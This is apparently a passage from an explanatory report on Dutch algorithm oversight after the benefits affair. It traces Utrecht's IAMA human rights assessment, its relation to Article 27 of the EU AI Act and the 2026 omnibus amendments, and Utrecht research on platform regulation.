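The ministry acknowledged that the study was limited and that its results do not hold for all agencies. Even so, it took the third result as proof that there is always "meaningful" human involvement. That reading is generous, since staff who open a file because a computer flagged it may be looking for something wrong. The researchers recommended further study of how risk selection affects the way staff treat a file, and the ministry agreed in the annex. Without that research, the agencies have shown only that a person is present, which is less than the condition requires.

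The researchers also suspected that agencies fail to recognise some of their risk-selection tools, because the line between ordinary selection and selection by profile is hard to draw. An agency that does not recognise a tool as risk selection will not test it for discrimination or register it by the end of 2026.

The weakness in testing for discrimination is the most serious finding, more than five years after the cabinet fell over the affair. Testing is difficult partly because an agency needs to know who has a migration background to find out whether an algorithm selects them too often, and privacy law restricts the use of such data. The Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis (CPB) has worked with Statistics Netherlands and UWV to develop a "selectivity scan", which links an agency's selections to the statistics office's data on characteristics such as sex and migration background.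 The agency learns whether its algorithm treats groups unequally without seeing the sensitive data. The scan can also reveal unequal treatment when people make the selection.

In September the Data Protection Authority told the Finance Ministry that the tax authority may, in exceptional cases, use sensitive personal data to check for discrimination (Monterie, 2026, *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole*).

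The IAMA has a modest role. In the June letter, the ministry listed it alongside the selectivity scan, a technical agreement on methods for testing profiling algorithms and a discrimination test for public services. The ministry promised to work out how these instruments relate and to merge them where possible. The IAMA's modest role seems fair, because Utrecht's questionnaire can prompt a team to ask whether its algorithm discriminates but was never meant to provide the data and statistical method needed to answer that.

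In the annex, the ministry also recommends the Code for Good Digital Public Governance (CODIO), another aid for thinking through ethical questions. It says there that it developed both CODIO and the IAMA itself, without crediting the Utrecht researchers who wrote the IAMA. "Developed" evidently includes work that the ministry commissioned, so the annex does not establish who wrote CODIO.

The agencies want time for these improvements, and the ministry has agreed to phase them in. It left any permanent funding to later budget decisions. The Data Protection Authority has separately urged the new cabinet to invest in the framework, the register and the capacity of supervisors.

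### The tax authority and the benefits agency

The two organisations closest to the benefits affair still have work to do. The Data Protection Authority has placed the tax authority under a multi-year supervision programme that covers, among other things, its risk-selection tools. The supervisor found that by November 2026 the tax authority had examined only 3 of 100 algorithms (Drimble, *Belastingdienst hield tot dusverre slechts 3 van 100 algoritmes tegen het licht*, 2026). Many of the other 97 may be harmless, but the tax authority can hardly be sure of that until it has examined them.

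Since 2022 the benefits agency (Dienst Toeslagen) has used an algorithm called Persoonlijk begeleiden ("personal guidance") to find parents who may have to repay a large amount of childcare benefit. The agency offers them a personal adviser, who helps them report changes in income or living situation before debts build up. Many parents in the childcare benefits affair never received this kind of help. By June 2024 more than 1,800 parents had accepted the offer, and the algorithm had found most of them.

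In May 2025 the Court of Audit found serious flaws in the algorithm. The court also worried that the agency could use what parents told their advisers for supervision or fraud detection, because colleagues who investigate abuse could read the advisers' notes. The third part of the IAMA deals with this kind of problem, in which an algorithm meant to help people feeds a harsher process.

On 5 December 2026 the agency was still using the algorithm and had not registered it, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), which cites the newspaper de Volkskrant. If the tool counts as risk selection, the agency has until the end of December to register it. Failing to do so would break an agreement within the government, but would not violate any law requiring registration.

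## The AI Act and EU platform rules

Article 27 of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, will require many public bodies to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. This is the closest that European law comes to what Dutch members of parliament asked for in 2022.

Some descriptions of the IAMA credit Utrecht with Article 27 of the EU AI Act. DataFest's speaker biography *Iris Muis* describes the IAMA as "now included in the EU AI Act as Article 27". This is wrong, because the Act neither names the IAMA nor reproduces its questions. *Is Europe ready to govern the age of algorithms?*, an event announcement from The Hague University of Applied Sciences, makes the milder claim that the IAMA "inspired" the article. That is possible, but the history of the law supports only a weak version of the claim.

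### How the assessment entered the law

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft placed most duties on providers, the organisations that develop AI systems. It did not require deployers, the organisations that use them, to assess the systems' effect on fundamental rights.

The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, adopted its position on the draft AI Act in December 2022 without requiring a fundamental rights impact assessment. The European Parliament added this requirement, as Article 29a, in the text it adopted on 14 June 2023.

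Parliament's version covered nearly every deployer of a high-risk AI system. A deployer had to verify that its use was lawful, describe the foreseeable effects on fundamental rights and plan how to reduce any harm. If it could not produce such a plan, it was not allowed to use the system. It also had to involve representatives of the people affected as far as possible, although small firms were exempt.

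The final law is much narrower. According to *Article 27* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the duty applies to public bodies, to private organisations that provide public services, and to deployers of systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A private company that uses AI to sort job applications therefore does not have to do the assessment, although the Act treats such a system as high-risk. *Big Tech companies are threatening the AI Act*, an Avaaz campaign page, accused companies of lobbying against assessments by private firms, and the final law exempts most private firms from the duty.

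The content shrank too. In a joint statement with other civil society groups, AlgorithmWatch (2024) objected that deployers must list the risks of harm but have no explicit duty to judge whether those risks are acceptable or to prevent them wherever possible. They only have to specify what they will do once harm occurs. The duty to involve outsiders had also disappeared.

### The Utrecht presentation in the European Parliament

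Schäfer and Muis presented the IAMA at "Fundamental Rights in the AI Act", an event organised by the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament. The Centre for Digital Humanities' interview *Data School as ethical guide for the digital government* (25 November 2022) describes Muis as having "just returned" from the trip. The event therefore probably took place that month, more than six months before Parliament voted in June 2023 and early enough to influence its text.

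The Utrecht researchers visited the European Parliament to talk about FRAIA while it was still writing its own position on the AI Act, which was a better time to influence the law than the final negotiations with the governments. Those negotiations were due to begin only on the evening of the June vote, according to Greens/EFA's *Breakthrough for regulating AI and banning discriminatory technologies* (2023). Utrecht University's undated news item, *Utrecht Data School was invited to the European Parliament to talk about FRAIA*, gives the impression that the negotiations had already begun.

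Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch MEP for GroenLinks, had invited them. As her political group's shadow rapporteur in the internal market committee, she negotiated the bill there on the group's behalf. In the interview, Muis explained that the Greens wanted input for the negotiations and that the IAMA's success in the Netherlands gave them "more negotiating power".

The talk could plausibly have helped the Greens argue for a new duty, because they could answer the objection that nobody could carry it out by pointing to Dutch agencies that were already doing something similar. Greens/EFA later listed the mandatory assessments "for certain AI deployers" among the improvements it had helped make to the Commission's proposal.

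However, the idea did not come from the event. Muis already expected the Act to include a human rights assessment, and Utrecht University described the talk as "inspiration" for an assessment that the law would probably contain anyway. The event did not persuade the governments either. The Council left the assessment out of its position a few weeks later, even though the speakers had included the Dutch state secretary for digitalisation, Alexandra van Huffelen, and a deputy prime minister of the Czech Republic, which was chairing the Council at the time.

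The wording of Article 29a does not suggest Utrecht's influence either. Parliament's text and the IAMA both cover the purpose of a system, the people it affects and the applicable law, but almost any impact assessment would. Parliament did not adopt the most distinctive part of the IAMA, the stepwise test of whether an algorithm is effective, necessary and proportionate. So the evidence supports, at most, the claim that Utrecht helped the Greens argue for an assessment they already wanted. Draft amendments from before and after November 2022, or a negotiator's account, could show whether Utrecht did more.

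### Other sources of the idea

*The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) traces the assessment to data protection law and to the human rights assessments that organisations carried out before the AI Act, with Danish and Canadian precedents. It also critically discusses the Dutch model.

Data protection law is probably the most important of these. Since 2018 the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has required organisations to carry out a data protection impact assessment before processing personal data in ways likely to put people's rights at high risk. EU lawmakers could therefore extend an existing duty and did not need to take the idea from a Dutch questionnaire.

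About a year before the Utrecht talk, Access Now and more than 110 other organisations published a joint statement with proposals to put fundamental rights at the centre of the Act, as reported in Scoop's *The EU Needs An Artificial Intelligence Act That Protects Fundamental Rights*. Among other things, they demanded that users of high-risk AI carry out and publish a fundamental rights impact assessment. Amnesty had called for a binding Dutch test even earlier. The network's researchers joined a campaign that was well under way and mainly contributed an example from practice.

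### The IAMA and Article 27 compared

| | IAMA | Parliament's Article 29a | Final Article 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | Any organisation, voluntarily | Nearly all deployers | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems |
| Which systems | Any algorithm, but mainly high-risk AI and algorithms with direct legal effects | High-risk AI on the Act's list, except in critical infrastructure | The same |
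| What it covers | Aim, data, use and human rights | Purpose, lawfulness, foreseeable effects, plan to reduce harm | How and how long the system will be used, who is affected, risks of harm, human oversight, response to harm |
| Must the user weigh harm against benefit? | Yes, and consider milder means | Not explicitly | Not explicitly |
| Must the user ever stop? | Yes, if the team cannot call the algorithm reasonable | Yes, if there is no plan to reduce the harm | The article sets no stopping point |
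| Who sees the result | The organisation decides | Public authorities publish a summary | The supervisor receives the results, and public authorities register a summary in an EU database |

The biggest difference is that Article 27 does not require an assessment of whether the impact on a person is proportionate to the algorithm's purpose. The Data School presents this question as central to the IAMA in its own summary.

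In the invented example used to explain the IAMA, the municipality's first design made welfare recipients born abroad three times as likely to be checked as everyone else. If the system counted as high-risk AI, Article 27 would require the municipality to name the group, describe the risk and explain how people could complain. The municipality could submit a complete assessment without justifying the difference or considering whether a letter to all recipients would work as well.

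The municipality would still be breaking equal treatment law. Public bodies must respect fundamental rights whatever is on their forms, and a data protection impact assessment must cover the necessity and proportionality of the processing. Article 27 does not lower these standards, but a supervisor who received only the Article 27 form might not discover that the municipality had failed to meet them.

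The European duty in Article 27 is stronger than the IAMA in other ways. It is binding, and the result goes to a supervisor. This provides the outside review that the IAMA lacks, if the supervisor has enough staff to carry it out. Public authorities must also register a summary, although the police and migration authorities do so in a section closed to the public.

The AI Act's scope leaves a gap that matters in the Netherlands, because a simple hand-written rule for selecting files may not count as AI, however harshly officials act on its results. The tax authority's risk model in the benefits affair would probably have counted as high-risk, since the Act lists AI that public authorities use to decide on benefits. The IAMA can be used for both kinds of algorithm.

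### A later date and an unfinished template

The EU has amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), generally known as the AI omnibus, which it adopted on 8 July and published on 24 July. Older descriptions of the Act that give August 2026 as the date from which deployers must do the assessment are therefore out of date. The lawmakers said they amended the Act mainly because technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities and procedures needed to apply it.

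The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the duties for the listed high-risk systems, including the Article 27 assessment, now apply from 2 December 2027. For systems they already use by that date, public authorities have until 2 August 2030, according to EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint analysis by European digital rights groups. That is more than nine years after the Dutch cabinet fell over the benefits affair. EDRi also warns that the delay encourages providers to put systems on the market before the new date, since most of the duties will then apply only if someone substantially modifies the system.

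The assessment remains, despite industry pressure to remove or replace it. However, deployers may now refer to relevant parts of their data protection impact assessment instead of repeating them. EDRi accepts that this can avoid pointless duplication, but worries that some deployers will claim the data protection assessment covers everything and skip the rest. In EDRi's view, most organisations focus on data security in their data protection assessments, while an AI system can also harm people in ways that have little to do with personal data.

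The 2026 evaluation of the IAMA supports this concern. Given the choice, organisations may well rely on the privacy assessment, which they already know how to write.

Much now depends on the template questionnaire that the AI Office, the Commission department that helps enforce the Act, has to develop for Article 27. It was still unfinished in June 2026. The AI Office cannot use the questionnaire to add a legal duty, but it can ask deployers to explain why they consider a risk acceptable, and many would answer simply because the question was on the form.

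The AI Office's template therefore gives Utrecht a second opportunity to influence the European assessment, possibly a better one than the 2022 event. CPDP's *Introducing FRAIA*, a workshop description from a privacy and data protection conference, mentions that Julia Straatman sits on Dutch and European standardisation committees and coordinates the IAMA's international spread. The committees do not write the template, but they give Utrecht a place in the same discussions.

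Utrecht's IAMA competes with *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, a five-phase guide from the European Center for Not-for-profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, aimed mainly at public bodies. The IAMA has been in use for longer, but the guide was designed for the AI Act from the start. Utrecht had to adapt the second version of the IAMA to Article 27 of the Act, so Utrecht and Brussels have influenced each other.

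### Use outside the Netherlands

The Data School has promoted the IAMA abroad since at least 2022. In 2023 Muis discussed it on a panel in Brussels with Paul Nemitz, an adviser in the Commission's justice department, according to the Centre for Digital Humanities' *Data School participates in Responsible AI Panel at CPDP Conference in Brussels* (2023). The panel was already discussing the latest amendments to the AI Act. A senior Commission official therefore heard about the IAMA, but the panel is not evidence that he acted on it.

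In *FRAIA*, the slides for the Council of Europe's webinar in July 2024, Muis listed Norway, Finland, Austria and Italy as countries that use the IAMA. This is the broadest claim about foreign use. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, with members such as Norway.

"Use" of the IAMA abroad can mean several things. In Utrecht University's *We want to take part in shaping the digital society*, Muis explains that a Norwegian ombudsman used the IAMA as input for a Norwegian guide against discrimination in technology. Utrecht's work thus influenced a foreign public body's advice, but this does not mean that Norwegian agencies fill in the questionnaire. For Finland, the article mentions an official who was coming to the Data School on a placement. The Utrecht tool that the Finnish government had translated was DEDA, the older aid for data ethics. The slides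 name Austria and Italy but give no details.

The slides also describe two Dutch assessments of legal tools. One tool was meant to match people who need legal aid with lawyers and mediators, and the other to help paralegals prepare cases for a judge. Both teams concluded that the risk was low, partly because people could still seek legal aid in other ways and staff kept a major role in preparing cases. The AI Act lists certain systems that assist judges as high-risk, with exceptions for narrow preparatory tasks, so an agency would have to check a tool's legal category as well as make its own risk assessment.

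### Utrecht's research on platforms

The network's other main subject is the power of online platforms. José van Dijck had set out an influential account of it with Thomas Poell and Martijn de Waal in *The Platform Society* (2018), a year before the network began. They argue that platforms collect data about what people do, make money from it and select what people see. As schools, hospitals and news organisations come to depend on platforms, commercial decisions begin to determine how well society protects public values such as privacy, accuracy and fairness. They conclude that governments should defend these values directly and not leave them to the market.

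Van Dijck has applied similar ideas to AI in local government. Utrecht University's *AI Act as the bottom, ethics as the ceiling* describes a meeting for municipalities where van Dijck argued that they needed both technical knowledge and the institutional judgement to ask how AI affects citizens.

Anna Gerbrandy's Modern Bigness project approaches platforms through competition law. Competition authorities traditionally look at whether a company can raise prices or shut out rivals. The largest technology companies can also influence public debate, politics and people's daily choices. Gerbrandy asks whether competition law should take this influence into account, and how it could do so without letting authorities punish any company they consider too big.

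Two EU laws from 2022 deal with similar problems. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks they create for society, including risks to fundamental rights, and to undergo independent audits. The Digital Markets Act imposes fixed duties on a few "gatekeepers", companies that control access to important digital markets, without requiring the Commission to prove an abuse of power each time.

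The first law fits van Dijck's concern with public values, and the second fits Gerbrandy's doubts about traditional competition law. But many scholars and regulators had reached similar conclusions. Three advisers appointed by the Commission had already called for stricter treatment of dominant platforms in 2019. It is unclear whether Utrecht researchers helped shape either law. Establishing that would require evidence such as a hearing, a consultation reply or a citation in the preparatory documents. The 2025 book *Governing the Digital Society*, named after the network, came too late to affect the text of either law, but it could still influence how the EU enforces or revises them.

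The omnibus has connected the platform rules with the AI Act. When a very large platform builds AI into its service, the Digital Services Act's risk assessment and audit are the starting point for checking the AI too. Oddly, this means a social media company must let independent auditors examine its assessment, while under Article 27 of the AI Act a public body such as a benefits agency need only send its own to a supervisor.

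Utrecht's clearest formal link to EU policy outside the IAMA is a 2021 report on algorithmic discrimination that Janneke Gerards wrote for the Commission with the legal scholar Raphaële Xenidis. European equality law protects people on a limited list of grounds, such as sex and ethnic origin, and the protection varies between areas of life. An algorithm can disadvantage people through combinations of data that do not neatly match any of these grounds, which makes discrimination harder to recognise and prove.

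The Commission ordered the report, but the AI Act it proposed that year did not require deployers to carry out an assessment. The omnibus has since addressed a related problem by allowing deployers of high-risk AI, and organisations that develop or use other AI systems, to process sensitive personal data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Lawmakers gave risk-scoring tools for public permits as an example. This permission may be more useful than another questionnaire to Dutch agencies that have struggled to test their algorithms for discrimination.
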